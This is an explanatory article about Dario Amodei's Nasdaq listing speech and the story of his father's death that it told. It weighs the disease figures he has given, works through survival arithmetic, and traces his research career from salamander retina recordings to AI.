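# Dario Amodei's story of his father's death in his Nasdaq speech

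## What Amodei said at the Nasdaq opening

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, and his sister Daniela is its president. On 19 November 2026 they rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq stock exchange to mark the first day of public trading in Anthropic's shares. In a speech shortly before the bell, Dario recalled that he and Daniela had lost their father to a disease for which a treatment arrived a few years later. He hoped that AI would bring such treatments sooner.

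The anecdote is brief, and Amodei had told it before. It is the basis for an argument that people die because treatments come late, that AI could make them come earlier, and that anyone who decides how fast to build AI has to take those deaths into account.

### The company and the listing

Anthropic was five years old when it went public. Dario, now 43, Daniela, 39, and five colleagues left OpenAI to found a company that would put safety more clearly first (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research. He has a doctorate in biophysics, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance a social mission against shareholders' interests.

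An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before the sale, the company gives investors a price range. Singh (2026) reported in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that Anthropic's range was $70 to $78 a share and that it settled on $83. At that price, the 980 million shares on offer were worth about $81.3 billion, a little over 5% of the company's total value of roughly $1.5 trillion. About $79.4 billion was due to Anthropic, before fees. The rest was for existing shareholders who sold part of their holdings, including the seven founders, who had each planned to sell about $250 million worth. The IPO was the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

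The opening bell is ceremonial. Nasdaq is an electronic market that opens at 9:30 in the morning whether or not anyone rings a bell, and the exchange lends its podium to companies with something to celebrate. A newly listed share usually starts trading some time after the bell, once the exchange has matched the first orders. At 10:15 CBS News was still describing Anthropic's first trade as upcoming. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price, which for a while put the company's value above $2 trillion. By the close its value had slipped to about $1.75 trillion.

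When Amodei spoke, his audience knew how much money the company had raised but not how the market would value it. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that key employees were with the siblings, while protesters outside called for a freeze on AI.

### How much of the speech is on record

EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) cites a transcript that the technology site TechCrunch published, but the news reports carry only extracts. Reporters quoted Amodei word for word on safety and on how little AI has achieved in medicine so far, but paraphrased the passage about his father. The substance of that passage is fairly certain, though its exact wording is not, and the paraphrases may have left out details.

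The substance of what Amodei said is well supported because two articles report it from different sources. Singh's article appeared in the Indian magazine *Open* about half an hour after the bell and relied on the live account of the ceremony in the British newspaper *The Guardian*. *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, which *Open* published the next morning, drew on remarks that the company had shared. Both articles describe the father's death, the treatment that came too late, and the hope that AI will help with the next one.

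The reports quote Amodei's safety pledge slightly differently. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he promises not to bend to "either business nor political pressure", while Open Magazine prints "or" instead of "nor". The meaning is the same, but the difference suggests that NPR transcribed the line as he delivered it and the magazine had a written text, though an editor may have corrected his grammar. The reports also disagree about the timing. NPR and Singh place the speech before the bell, while the Greek news site Newpost.gr, in *Anthropic* (2026), places it just after the company joined the exchange. The most likely explanation is that the text went out to the press after the event.

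One comparison that readers may associate with the speech comes from an interview Amodei gave CNBC that day. Huamani reports that he likened the pace of AI to a car that could now go 200 miles an hour, which his company chose to drive at 90. Amodei also said that the goal is "to make the whole industry better", whoever happens to be winning, at an event CBS News covered the same morning. This remark may well be part of the speech, but the CBS report doesn't make that clear.

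The figures about the disease were also in print well before the listing. Singh's article opens with a cure rate of roughly 95%, then describes a gap of three or four years between the death and the improvement, citing an earlier podcast interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for the gap. Both figures had appeared in Fortune (2025), where Amodei described a rise from 50% to about 95% within three or four years of his father's death. They are therefore poor evidence of what he said at Nasdaq, though they are good evidence of what he has said over time.

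### From the father to the safety pledge

None of these reports follows the speech from start to finish, so reconstructing its order is partly guesswork. Singh moves from Amodei's father to the treatment that came too late, and then to AI. NPR summarises the speech as covering AI's benefits and then its risks, and prints the safety pledge and a sentence about the company's finances back to back. Together, these suggest that the speech began with the good AI might do, mentioned the father near the start of that part, and ended on safety.

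In Open Magazine's paraphrase, Amodei said that his and Daniela's father died of a disease that doctors could treat just a few years later, and he gave this as an example of how slowly medical progress can reach the people who need it. He connected the loss with his interest in medical research. According to an earlier CMSWire profile, Amodei moved his graduate studies at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology after his father, Riccardo, died in 2006.

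After talking about his family, Amodei said that researchers in protein folding (the study of how proteins take their shape), drug design, cancer genetics and clinical trials were finding that Claude let them work in a fraction of the time they would have needed a few years earlier. The magazine's account includes no measurements to support this claim, and Amodei heads the company that sells Claude. The claim needs outside evidence more than any other part of the speech, though that is no reason to dismiss it.

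Amodei then repeated a forecast he has made in various forms for years, that powerful AI working alongside people could fit a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. "Powerful AI" is his term for systems that surpass leading human experts in most fields and can work on their own. Newpost.gr adds that, in the future he described, cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness could disappear within those ten years. This is the boldest version of the forecast in the coverage, but it is a Greek paraphrase of English remarks and may not match his exact words.

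He qualified the forecast by saying, "At this point, all we have are early results." Experiments and clinical trials would still take time, although he expected AI to speed them up substantially. This is a notable concession for a speech at a stock-market debut, where he could easily have let the audience think the cures were already on their way.

According to EconoTimes, Amodei named the risks of AI as misuse by individuals or states, economic disruption, and loss of control over AI systems. He said there was "a gigantic difference" between how AI would go if people paid little attention to safety and how it would go if they were "obsessed with safety", and that Anthropic had been obsessed with it from the beginning. He pledged that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not yield to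 business or political pressure. He added that the day's proceeds only strengthened the company's "resolve to do the right thing".

The story of his father's death no doubt moves people, but it also suits Amodei's argument about AI. Riccardo Amodei died of a disease that doctors learned to treat a few years later. If the disease were still incurable, his death would show only that medicine has limits. Instead, his family lacked time, which Amodei says AI can supply. Listeners need only believe that AI might speed up discoveries humans would have made anyway, which is much easier to believe than that it will discover what no human could. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade then sounds like a larger version of the same speedup.

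The story also explains why Amodei is building a technology that he warns could be catastrophic. Readers of the prospectus might have wondered about this, since it warned investors that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Going ahead despite such risks requires a very strong reason, and preventing the deaths that delay would cause is among the strongest.

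When Fortune reported the story in 2025, Amodei was using it to answer critics who called him a "doomer" and accused him of wanting to slow AI down. His point was that he understood the urgency because his father had died before a cure arrived. At Nasdaq he told the story in the same speech as a promise to go as slowly as safety requires. The two can be reconciled, but the combination is somewhat awkward. If people die because a treatment arrives a few years late, people could also die because the AI that might produce treatments arrives a few years late. Amodei doesn't address this in the reported parts of the speech.

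### What the press made of it

Singh built a whole article around the father, but other coverage gave the story less room. Open Magazine's second article led with the forecast and the safety pledge and mentioned the family only well down the page. Newpost.gr only alluded to the death, saying that Amodei knows from personal experience what can be lost by waiting for medicine to advance. EconoTimes reported the pledge and the risks but left the father out. ABC News also left him out, though its profile covers Amodei's biophysics doctorate and his work on biomedical data at Stanford, where the story would have fitted.

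This is not very surprising, since the story was at least a year old, while the record sum and the pledge were new. Reporters could also test the pledge. NPR asked legal experts about it, and they said the demands of a public listing might interfere with decisions such as holding back a risky model. One of them, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, pointed to the money that staff and founders now have at stake. By NPR's count, each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion.

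Singh also wanted to test the story. He compared the billions raised with the three or four years between Riccardo Amodei's death and the better cure rate. He argued that by speaking of his father, Amodei had invited shareholders and patients to ask, "How much of that time can Anthropic help a scientist save?" In Singh's view, the public should judge the company by the research time it saves.

Singh's proposal is attractive because it holds Anthropic to the benefit its chief executive advertises and ignores the share price. But Amodei himself told a story and set no target in the reported remarks. The measure would also be hard to apply, because somebody would have to estimate how long each piece of research would have taken without Claude, and that estimate would most likely come from Anthropic or its customers. It also leaves out harm, which took up much of the rest of the speech. The more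 basic problem is that saving scientists time doesn't necessarily save patients time. A laboratory that finishes an analysis in a week instead of a month has saved three weeks by Singh's measure, even if the drug then spends just as long in clinical trials and reaches patients on the same day.

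## The father's illness and the cure that came later

Riccardo Amodei was a leather craftsman from Italy who raised his two children in San Francisco. He was ill for a long time and died in 2006, when Dario was 22 or 23 and new to graduate school.

Little else about Riccardo is public. Alex Kantrowitz, who profiled Dario for Big Technology (2025), and Jewish Insider (2026) both describe Riccardo as a trained leathersmith. His wife, Elena Engel, ran renovation and construction projects for libraries in Berkeley and San Francisco. According to Wikiwand's *Dario Amodei*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, Riccardo came from Massa Marittima, a town in Tuscany. Dario told Kantrowitz that he was close to both parents and that he most remembers the strong sense of responsibility they gave him.

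Colin Shelley writes in *Dario Amodei Family History*, a page on the family-history blog Select Surnames, that Riccardo was born in 1951, moved to San Francisco with Elena in the early 1980s and died at 55. These dates are plausible, but Shelley gives no source for them. He also puts Dario on the OpenAI team that released ChatGPT in 2022, although Dario had left the company in December 2020. Riccardo's age at death is therefore less certain than the year he died, which Dario has given.

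### One interview, several tellings

All the published figures about the disease come from one interview, which Kantrowitz conducted with Amodei at Anthropic's headquarters in July 2025 for both the profile and an episode of his *Big Technology Podcast*. The profile came out on 29 July and the podcast on 30 July. The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript, which shows how the figures came up.

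Kantrowitz raised the subject, saying that people who had known Amodei for years had told him the father's illness had a big impact on the son. Amodei replied that his father had been ill for a long time, and talked about his own move into biology. Kantrowitz then said he had heard, though he could be wrong, that the illness was "largely incurable" when Riccardo had it. Amodei said yes. Kantrowitz suggested that advances had since made it much more manageable, and Amodei agreed again before giving figures of his own. He said the cure rate went from 50% to roughly 95% "maybe three or four years after" his father died.

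Lichtenberg (2025) retold the story in the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* two days after the podcast. The Nasdaq speech came almost sixteen months later.

| Telling | Time from the death to the cure | What changed for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, 29 July 2025 (Big Technology) | Within four years | From 50% fatal to 95% curable |
| Podcast, 30 July 2025 (The Singju Post) | "Maybe three or four years" | Cure rate from 50% to roughly 95%, for an illness Amodei agreed had been "largely incurable" |
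| Fortune, 1 August 2025 (Lichtenberg) | Three or four years | Cure rate from 50% to roughly 95% |
| Nasdaq speech, 19 November 2026 (Open Magazine) | A few years | A treatment became available |

These accounts all come from Amodei, so their agreement confirms less than it might seem. The profile and the podcast draw on the same interview, and Lichtenberg worked from the podcast, so Amodei is the only source for the percentages. The speech was a separate occasion, and it shows that he has kept to the outline of the story.

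The retellings also make the story slightly more definite. Lichtenberg left out Amodei's "maybe", and Kantrowitz changed "maybe three or four years" to "within four years", which sounds like an upper limit. Amodei was giving a rough recollection of events from the late 2000s, so the better cure rate probably arrived in 2009 or 2010, give or take a year.

Kantrowitz also attributed the change to a new breakthrough. "Breakthrough" is a fair word, because Amodei had spoken of someone who worked on the cure and managed to find it. But it's unclear from the interview how sudden the improvement was. Amodei's sentence about the cure rate would also fit a rise over several years, in which case some patients benefited well before 2010.

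A slip of the tongue has also caused some confusion. Later in the interview, while objecting to the label "doomer", Amodei said his father died because of "cures that could have happened a few years later". He plainly meant "earlier", and Kantrowitz corrected the word in square brackets when he quoted the line in the profile. The transcript keeps the original wording.

Kantrowitz interviewed more than two dozen people for the profile, and some told him about the illness before he asked Amodei about it. Jade Wang, who dated Amodei in the early 2010s, told Kantrowitz that the death had shaped the course of Amodei's life. These accounts make it very unlikely that Amodei invented the story in 2025 to answer his critics. They are much weaker evidence for the percentages, since his friends probably learned about the disease from him.

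### "Largely incurable" and a 50% cure rate

Within about a minute, Amodei both agreed that the disease had been largely incurable and said that doctors had been curing half the people who had it. Few people would call a disease largely incurable if half its patients recovered. Lichtenberg avoided the problem by leaving out the exchange about incurability, which Kantrowitz also left out of the profile.

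The phrase was Kantrowitz's, and he said he had heard it second-hand. Amodei may have just been agreeing with the general point that medicine could do far less then than now, before giving a more exact answer, as people often do in conversation. If so, the 50% figure deserves more weight, because Amodei volunteered it.

The two statements could also describe different times. Riccardo was ill for a long time, and "when he had it" covers that whole time. The disease might have been largely incurable when he first fell ill, with the cure rate reaching 50% only by the time he died.

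The two statements could also describe different patients. A cure rate is an average, so a disease that doctors cured in half of all cases may still have been close to hopeless in Amodei's father's case. Amodei would then have been right on both points if he was thinking of his father when he agreed that the disease was incurable, and of everyone who had it when he gave the 50% figure.

In Open Magazine's paraphrase of the Nasdaq speech, a treatment "became available" a few years after the death, which slightly suggests that the illness had been incurable until then. But a reporter condensing a speech could easily write this about a much better treatment replacing a mediocre one, so the wording is weak evidence.

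These explanations are guesses, and they cannot be ranked with any confidence while the disease is unnamed. The first requires the fewest assumptions, since it supposes only that Amodei did not stop to correct an interviewer's adjective while talking about his father's death.

### What the figures mean for one patient

Suppose 100 people have the disease and everyone who isn't cured dies of it. The old treatment cures 50 of them, and the other 50 die. The new treatment cures 95, so 5 die, 45 fewer than under the old one.

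Riccardo died, so he belongs among the 50 patients whom the old treatment didn't save, and his chance of surviving with the new treatment depends on how many of those 50 it would have saved. The 45-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival applies to a newly diagnosed patient whose outcome is still unknown.

If the new treatment cures everyone the old one cured, then the 5 people who still die are all among the 50 who would have died under the old one. The other 45 live, so a typical member of that group has a 90% chance of surviving with the new treatment.

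In general, if the old cure rate is *p* and the new one is *q*, the share of the earlier deaths that the new treatment prevents is

1 − (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.50 and *q* at 0.95, this gives 1 − 0.05/0.50, which is 0.90.

The assumption that everyone curable before stays curable is cautious, because dropping it can only raise the figure from 90%. If the new treatment fails 2 people whom the old one would have cured, there are still 5 deaths in total, so only 3 are among the 50 people the old treatment would have failed. The other 47, or 94%, survive.

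By this formula, the confusion over "largely incurable" makes little difference. If the old cure rate had been 10% instead of 50%, the new treatment would have saved about 94% of the people who died. The result depends more on the new rate, which Amodei gave as "roughly 95%". If that rate had been 90%, with the old rate at 50%, the figure would drop to 80%.

Wang made the same point without numbers when she told Kantrowitz that the timing of the cure was the difference between Amodei's father "most likely dying and most likely living". "Most likely living" fits the figures well, whether one uses the 95% for a new patient or the 90% for someone who would otherwise have died. But "most likely dying" fits poorly with a cure rate of 50%, which makes a patient as likely to live as to die. It would fit better if the disease was largely incurable or if his own odds were worse than average. Wang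 may also have been speaking loosely about a man she already knew had died. She dated Amodei some years after the death, so her remark is better evidence of how he understood the loss than of what his father's doctors would have said in 2006.

### Was he a typical patient?

The 90% figure applies to Riccardo only if he was typical of the people who died, and there is some reason to doubt that he was. Patients differ in age, general health, how far the disease has advanced, and what treatment they have already had. Riccardo had been ill for a long time, which could mean that his case was mild enough to live with for years, or that it had not responded to treatment.

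As an invented example, suppose that 10 of the 50 people who die under the old treatment have an especially stubborn form of the disease, and that all 5 people who die under the new treatment are among those 10. The cure rates are still 50% and 95%. But a patient with the stubborn form has only a 50% chance of surviving with the new treatment, while the other 40 would all live. We can't tell from Amodei's percentages which group his father would have been in.

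The three or four years that Amodei describes run from Riccardo's death to the improvement in the cure rate. A treatment that arrived the week before he died would probably not have helped him, and many treatments work better early in an illness than late. Three or four years is therefore the least by which the cure would have had to come sooner to save him. It might have had to come four or five years sooner, or more, depending on when he would have needed it, and he would also have needed access to it.

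The calculation also assumes that the treatment caused the rise in the cure rate. Cure rates can rise for other reasons. For example, if doctors start to find milder cases that they used to miss, a larger share of patients will recover even though no individual patient's chances have improved. Amodei clearly believes that the cure made the difference, and a jump from 50% to 95% in a few years would be hard to explain by better detection alone. But people outside the family can't check this against the disease's records, because they don't know which disease it was.

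According to Kantrowitz, Wang explained that Riccardo might still be with his family if science had moved a little faster. By Shelley's dates, he would have been about 74 when Wang said this. Many people live to that age, but we can't tell from the cure rate for one disease whether he would have, since he could have survived it in 2006 and later died of something else.

### What would settle it

Amodei does not name the disease in any of these tellings. In the profile, Kantrowitz describes it only as rare. The percentages are too rough to identify the disease, since Amodei was speaking from memory and more than one disease could fit them. Guessing would also intrude on a family that has chosen to keep the matter private.

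Because the name of the disease is private, readers have only Amodei's word for the figures. If they knew the name, they could look up how many patients recovered in 2006 and in 2010, and whether the 95% applied to all patients or only to those in a clinical trial, who are often healthier than others. They could also check when the treatment first became available and whether it came from a single discovery.

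Amodei is a better witness than most because he had the training, and every reason, to follow what happened to the disease afterwards. But he has also used the story to defend his views on AI, and it helps his case more if the gap was short and the improvement large. Checking his figures would still require the medical record. It is reasonable to accept that his father died of a disease that doctors became much better at curing soon afterwards, and to treat 50%, 95% and "three or four years" as one well-informed man's recollection.

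## From physics to biology to AI

The figures for the disease depend on Amodei's memory, but his career after 2006 is documented. He moved from cosmology to nerve cells in the salamander eye, then to tumour proteins, and by the end of 2014 to AI. He says his father's death influenced these moves.

Amodei was in high school in San Francisco during the dot-com boom, which bored him. He told Kantrowitz, in the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, that he was interested in "discovering fundamental scientific truth". He started college at Caltech and finished at Stanford. He then went to Princeton to become a theoretical physicist and spent his first few months there on cosmology.

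Riccardo died around that time. Amodei calls the death "one of the things that convinced me to go into biology", where he hoped to do something about human illness. He started talking to people in his department who worked on biophysics and on computational neuroscience, the mathematical study of how nerve cells process information. He could therefore change subject without leaving his department or giving up physics. The Hertz Foundation, a charity that made him a fellow in 2007, lists his doctorate as physics in its profile *Dario Amodei, PhD*. His doctoral research applied statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of interacting particles, to circuits of nerve cells.

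### Recording every cell in a patch of retina

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate layers to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. All the visual information that the brain receives from the eye passes through these ganglion cells. They lie in a thin layer, so a flat grid of electrodes pressed against a piece of retina is close to all the ganglion cells in that piece.

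In the retina it is also clear what a complete recording would be, because each small part of the scene maps onto one group of neighbouring ganglion cells. In the salamander, two of these cells carry overlapping information if they are within about 200 micrometres (0.2 mm) of each other, and a circle of that radius holds about 200 cells. A recording of all 200 captures nearly everything the eye sends to the brain about one spot. If the recording misses some cells, two others may seem to influence each other when both are really following a third, unrecorded cell.

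Stephanie Palmer, who was at Princeton at the same time as Amodei, told Big Technology that he was drawn to the chance to understand what every cell in a population was doing. "He wasn't trying to be an ophthalmologist," she said.

No existing equipment could do this. One array had electrodes close enough together to record every cell, but it had only 30 of them, so it covered too small an area. Larger arrays covered enough of the retina but recorded only one or two types of cell completely. Amodei and his colleagues in the laboratory of Michael Berry, who studies the retina, built a new array. *Mapping a Complete Neural Population in the Retina* describes it as a grid of 252 electrodes, 30 micrometres apart, on a square 450 micrometres wide. Amodei and Olivier Marre share first place among the paper's seven authors. This array is the sensor that Kantrowitz credits Amodei with co-inventing.

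The array measured voltage, which dips briefly in the fluid around a ganglion cell when the cell fires. Several nearby electrodes register the dip at different strengths. The team then had to work out from 252 voltage traces which cell had fired and when, which is hard because neighbouring cells often fire together and their signals overlap.

Their software first learned a template for each cell, the typical pattern its spike leaves across the grid. It then found the template that best matched a stretch of the recording, subtracted it, and repeated the search on what was left. To test the method, the team added artificial spikes to real recordings at known times. The software missed or falsely detected fewer than 0.2% of the strong spikes, and its error rate stayed below 2.5% across the range of spike strengths found in almost all the recorded cells.

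To check how many of the ganglion cells they were recording, the team put dye on the stump of the optic nerve, and it travelled back into the cells. The array was transparent, so they could photograph the dyed cells lying on it. In one retina they counted 242 cells in the photograph and 228 in the recording, or 94%. "Complete" describes the best result better than the usual one, since another recording detected only about 80%.

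The animals were larval tiger salamanders. Salamander retina is unusually robust and keeps responding to light for a long time outside the body, according to the review *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist’s brain*. About 8% of the cells had no measurable receptive field, meaning that the standard test found no part of the scene that made them fire. Yet they responded reliably to films and moving bars. A researcher recording one cell at a time might well have discarded them as faulty.

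Later arrays were far larger. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* describes one that detected spikes on 34,187 electrodes at once in a mouse retina.

### What the cells did together

In his 2011 thesis, *Network-Scale Electrophysiology: Measuring and Understanding the Collective Behavior of Neural Circuits*, Amodei studied whether a group of neurons behaves in ways that can't be seen by examining each neuron alone. Physics has many examples of such behaviour. A single water molecule is neither solid nor liquid, because those words describe how large numbers of molecules behave together.

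The Hertz Foundation (2012) gave the thesis one of its three prizes that year, worth $5,000. The foundation said Amodei had found ways to record, and if desired drive, almost every neuron in a patch of retina half a millimetre wide. It said he had also built models that described the network better than earlier ones and gave strong evidence of "critical phenomena", which theorists had long predicted. His adviser was William Bialek, a physicist who works on biological problems.

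The details are in a series of papers that Amodei wrote with Bialek, Berry and others, with Gašper Tkačik as first author. *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the team showed a retina a 19-second film of fish swimming in a tank 297 times. They selected 160 cells with stable recordings and divided time into 20-millisecond slices. In each slice a cell either fires or stays silent, so the state of the network is a row of 160 yes-or-no values.

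Even 100 cells have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰, so no experiment could run long enough to measure how often each one occurs. In groups of 120 cells, the team saw about 127,000 different patterns, and about 118,000 of them appeared only once. So they needed a model that could estimate a pattern's probability from a much smaller set of measurements.

They used a maximum entropy model. Of all the probability distributions that match certain measured averages, it is the most random one, so it adds no structure that the data don't require. Its form is

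*P*(σ) = (1/*Z*) exp[Σ *h*ᵢσᵢ + ½ Σ *J*ᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + *V*(*K*)].

Here σᵢ is +1 if cell *i* fires and −1 if it doesn't, and *h*ᵢ sets how readily that cell fires. *J*ᵢⱼ sets how strongly cells *i* and *j* tend to fire together or separately. *V*(*K*) depends only on *K*, the number of cells firing at once, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For 100 cells there are 100 values of *h* and 4,950 of *J*, and *V* adds about 100 more. Physicists use almost the same formula for magnets, so Amodei's training applied directly. In a magnet, tiny magnetic "spins" that point up or down take the place of cells that fire or stay silent.

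Pairs of cells were only weakly correlated. The median correlation was 0.017, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, so the cells could look practically independent when studied only in pairs. But in groups of 40 cells, ten fired in the same 20 milliseconds about 10,000 times more often than independent cells would have. A group of 40 contains 780 pairs, and the weak correlations across nearly all of them added up to a large effect.

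The team could also predict when a cell would fire from what the other cells were doing, without any information about the film. The signal is therefore redundant, and the brain could in principle correct for a cell that misfires, much as a reader corrects a misprint from the rest of the word. Recordings from an isolated retina can't show whether the brain does this. The patterns also fell into clusters. When the same moment of film was repeated, the retina almost never produced exactly the same pattern, but it very often returned to the same cluster. *Error-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code*, a later study of about 150 cells, also found that such clusters were far more reliable than single patterns.

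### The critical point

The "critical phenomena" in the thesis are named after critical points in physics. A critical point is a condition on the border between two kinds of behaviour, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Fluctuations become unusually large near it. In *The simplest maximum entropy model for collective behavior in a neural network*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2012) had looked for collective behaviour with a deliberately crude model. In *Thermodynamics for a network of neurons*, Tkačik, Mora and colleagues (2014) made the fullest case for a critical point.

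Their argument compares how rare a pattern is with how many patterns are equally rare. Spikes are uncommon, so a pattern with two spikes is usually less likely than a pattern with one. But 160 cells can produce only 160 patterns with one spike, against 12,720 with two. To measure the trade-off, take the most likely pattern, which is complete silence, and call its probability *P*₀. The rarity of any other pattern is then

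*E* = −ln(*P*/*P*₀),

and *S*(*E*) is the logarithm of the number of patterns with rarity close to *E*.

In most large systems, nearly all the patterns that occur are about equally rare. If someone tosses a biased coin a million times, the share of heads will almost certainly be close to the coin's bias, and all sequences with such a share are about equally likely. In the retina, no single level of rarity dominated. *S* was equal to *E* within small errors, and a straight line through the data had a slope of 0.974, give or take 0.021, so patterns that were ten times rarer were also ten times more numerous. For 120 cells, this balance held across a range of probabilities spanning a factor of about ten billion.

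Because of this balance, patterns that are individually very rare appear often. By the 2013 paper's estimate, about a tenth of the patterns the team saw were so unlikely that each should occur only about once in fifty years. When Tkačik and his colleagues made the correlations in their model stronger or weaker than the real ones, the balance disappeared. The real retina seemed to be close to the one setting that produced the balance.

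A physicist normally has to adjust temperature and pressure carefully to bring a substance to a critical point, so it would be surprising if the retina were at one without such adjustment. Tkačik and colleagues advised scepticism and examined other explanations. Independent cells with very different firing rates can produce some of the same signs as a critical point. But 160 independent cells with the measured rates would have shown the same pattern at two random moments less than once in a billion tries, while the real cells did so about 4% of the time. Part of that 4% comes from pairs of moments when no cell fired, but such moments are themselves far more common than they would be if the cells were independent.

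A shared, fluctuating input to all the cells is harder to rule out. Random checkerboards and plain flickering light gave results similar to the film's, so the film was not the reason. But the team conceded that almost any correlation could come from fluctuations nobody has measured. They proposed a test in which a sudden change in what the eye sees should push the network away from the critical point, and the network should drift back as the eye adapts. The Hertz Foundation's claim of "strong evidence" thus goes further than Amodei and his co-authors did in 2014, when they wrote of "signs" and left the matter to larger experiments.

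### Tumour proteins at Stanford

After Princeton, Amodei took a research post at Stanford's medical school under Parag Mallick. According to Big Technology, he studied proteins in and around tumours in order to detect metastatic cancer cells, the ones that spread to other parts of the body. The work had a medical aim from the outset, unlike the research on the retina. (Mallick's subject was cancer, and Amodei's choice of his laboratory is no clue to what Riccardo had.)

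The main tool was mass spectrometry. Researchers cut the proteins in a sample into short chains called peptides, give the peptides an electric charge, and measure their mass. Software then identifies the proteins they came from. Amodei used these measurements to model how a cell's proteins act as a network, and to look for biomarkers, which are molecules whose presence or amount indicates a disease. A cell contains thousands of kinds of protein, and a single run of the instrument detects only some of the peptides.

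Lessie, a website that appears to reproduce his CV, credits him with a technique that detected 25% more peptides per run and a method for telling cancer cells from normal ones. The second method used a physical model and a linear classifier, which adds up weighted measurements to classify each cell. A CV is a weak source for how well a method worked, but this one fits Anthropic's description of the post, which ABC News repeats, as one in which he applied machine learning to biomedical data. So Amodei was using simple methods related to modern AI on medical problems before he left biology.

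### "Beyond human scale"

Amodei says he left biology because its problems came to seem "beyond human scale". A living cell has so many interacting parts that, in his view, no one person can know everything needed to understand it. That would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, who often struggle to share and combine what they know. AI was just starting to produce striking results, and it seemed to him the only technology that could overcome these limits.

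Amodei makes two complaints, one about the size of the problem and one about how badly people pool their knowledge. His own research supports the first to some extent. Recordings from 252 electrodes contained too many spikes to sort by hand, so the team automated most of the work and ran it overnight on a cluster of 416 processors. The seven authors needed a better instrument and a good program, but they did the thinking themselves. Their work supports using more computing in biology, though it does not by itself show that biology needs machines that can stand in for researchers.

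Amodei had also experienced the second problem himself. Berry told Big Technology that Amodei was the most talented graduate student he'd ever had, but that his interest in technology and teamwork suited him badly to a system that rewards individual achievement. If scientists fail to combine their knowledge because their careers depend on personal credit, universities could address this by changing what they reward. Amodei's argument is strongest where the obstacle is the quantity of knowledge, which no change in incentives would reduce.

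Amodei told Kantrowitz that biology's problems had looked "almost intractable" without AI, "or at least too slow moving". Only the second description fits his father Riccardo's disease, since researchers found the better treatment without AI.

He then looked for a company that could pay for AI research. He considered founding one or joining Google, but the Chinese search company Baidu had given the researcher Andrew Ng $100 million to build an AI team. Some of the team had doubts about hiring a biologist until one of them, Greg Diamos, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford. Amodei joined in November 2014.

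At Baidu, he and his colleagues found that their speech recognition systems improved steadily as they added data and computing power. He then spent ten months at Google's AI laboratory and moved to OpenAI in 2016. He led the work there on the language model GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, before he co-founded Anthropic.

### How far the death explains the career

The timing supports Amodei's account of why he went into biology, but it can't show how much of the change was due to his father's death and how much to his new department. Riccardo had been ill for a long time when his son chose theoretical physics, so the illness alone had not turned Amodei towards medicine. He changed course within months of reaching Princeton, around the time his father died. But Princeton also had physicists who studied living things, and many graduate students change subject in their first year.

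Amodei calls the death "one of the things" that moved him, and he has not given a full list of the others. When Kantrowitz suggested that his whole career had been an attempt to spare other people the same experience, Amodei answered, "I think that's a piece of it." Kantrowitz goes further in the profile, writing that the rest of Amodei's life has in some ways been dedicated to addressing the loss.

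Jade Wang, who knew Amodei years before he had an AI company to defend, also thinks his father's death shaped his life. But she said so in 2025, and even someone close to him could only guess what he would have done if his father had lived.

The research on the retina fits Amodei's account less well, though it doesn't refute it. The papers deal with how cells jointly represent a scene, not with disease, and Palmer remembers a student who wanted complete data. Amodei was a physicist with no record in medicine, so it made sense for him to enter biology where his mathematics was useful. Basic research also leads to treatments, though often slowly and in unplanned ways. But a wish to cure illness would not by itself lead anyone to the salamander retina, so his taste for physics and measurement must have strongly influenced his choice.

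His work on cancer is better evidence, because he went to a medical school after his doctorate when he was free to go elsewhere. The Hertz Foundation also reported in November 2012 that he had been involved with the start-up Applied Proteomics and hoped to found his own company within a few years. So he was moving towards medicine and business two years before he joined Baidu.

The account is still retrospective. Amodei gave it to Kantrowitz nineteen years after the death, when he knew how his career had turned out, and people looking back tend to see a more direct path than they saw at the time. An explanation he wrote in 2006 or 2007 would be stronger evidence than any later interview. Candidates for the Hertz fellowship submit a long written application, and he may have explained his change of subject there.

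The death explains less about his move from biology to AI. A biologist who had lost nobody could find the argument about human scale just as convincing, and Berry's remarks suggest that Amodei had other reasons to leave academia. Amodei also says that the steady improvement he saw at Baidu, a discovery about computers, had "a big impact on me". He says that helping people can require a long path through a company and technical work far from the goal. That may be true, but it makes his motive hard to test, because almost any job in AI could count as a step along that path.

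Amodei might well have reached AI even if his father had not died. Jared Kaplan, another Hertz Fellow and a co-founder of Anthropic, went from theoretical physics into AI without first becoming a biologist. The death better explains the eight years Amodei spent in biology before moving into AI.

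## How to count the cost of a late cure

Amodei's story is about one patient, but his argument applies to everyone who died of the disease while the better treatment was being developed. The number of lives an earlier treatment would have saved depends on how common the disease is, how much the treatment improves a patient's chance of survival, and how much sooner it could have arrived.

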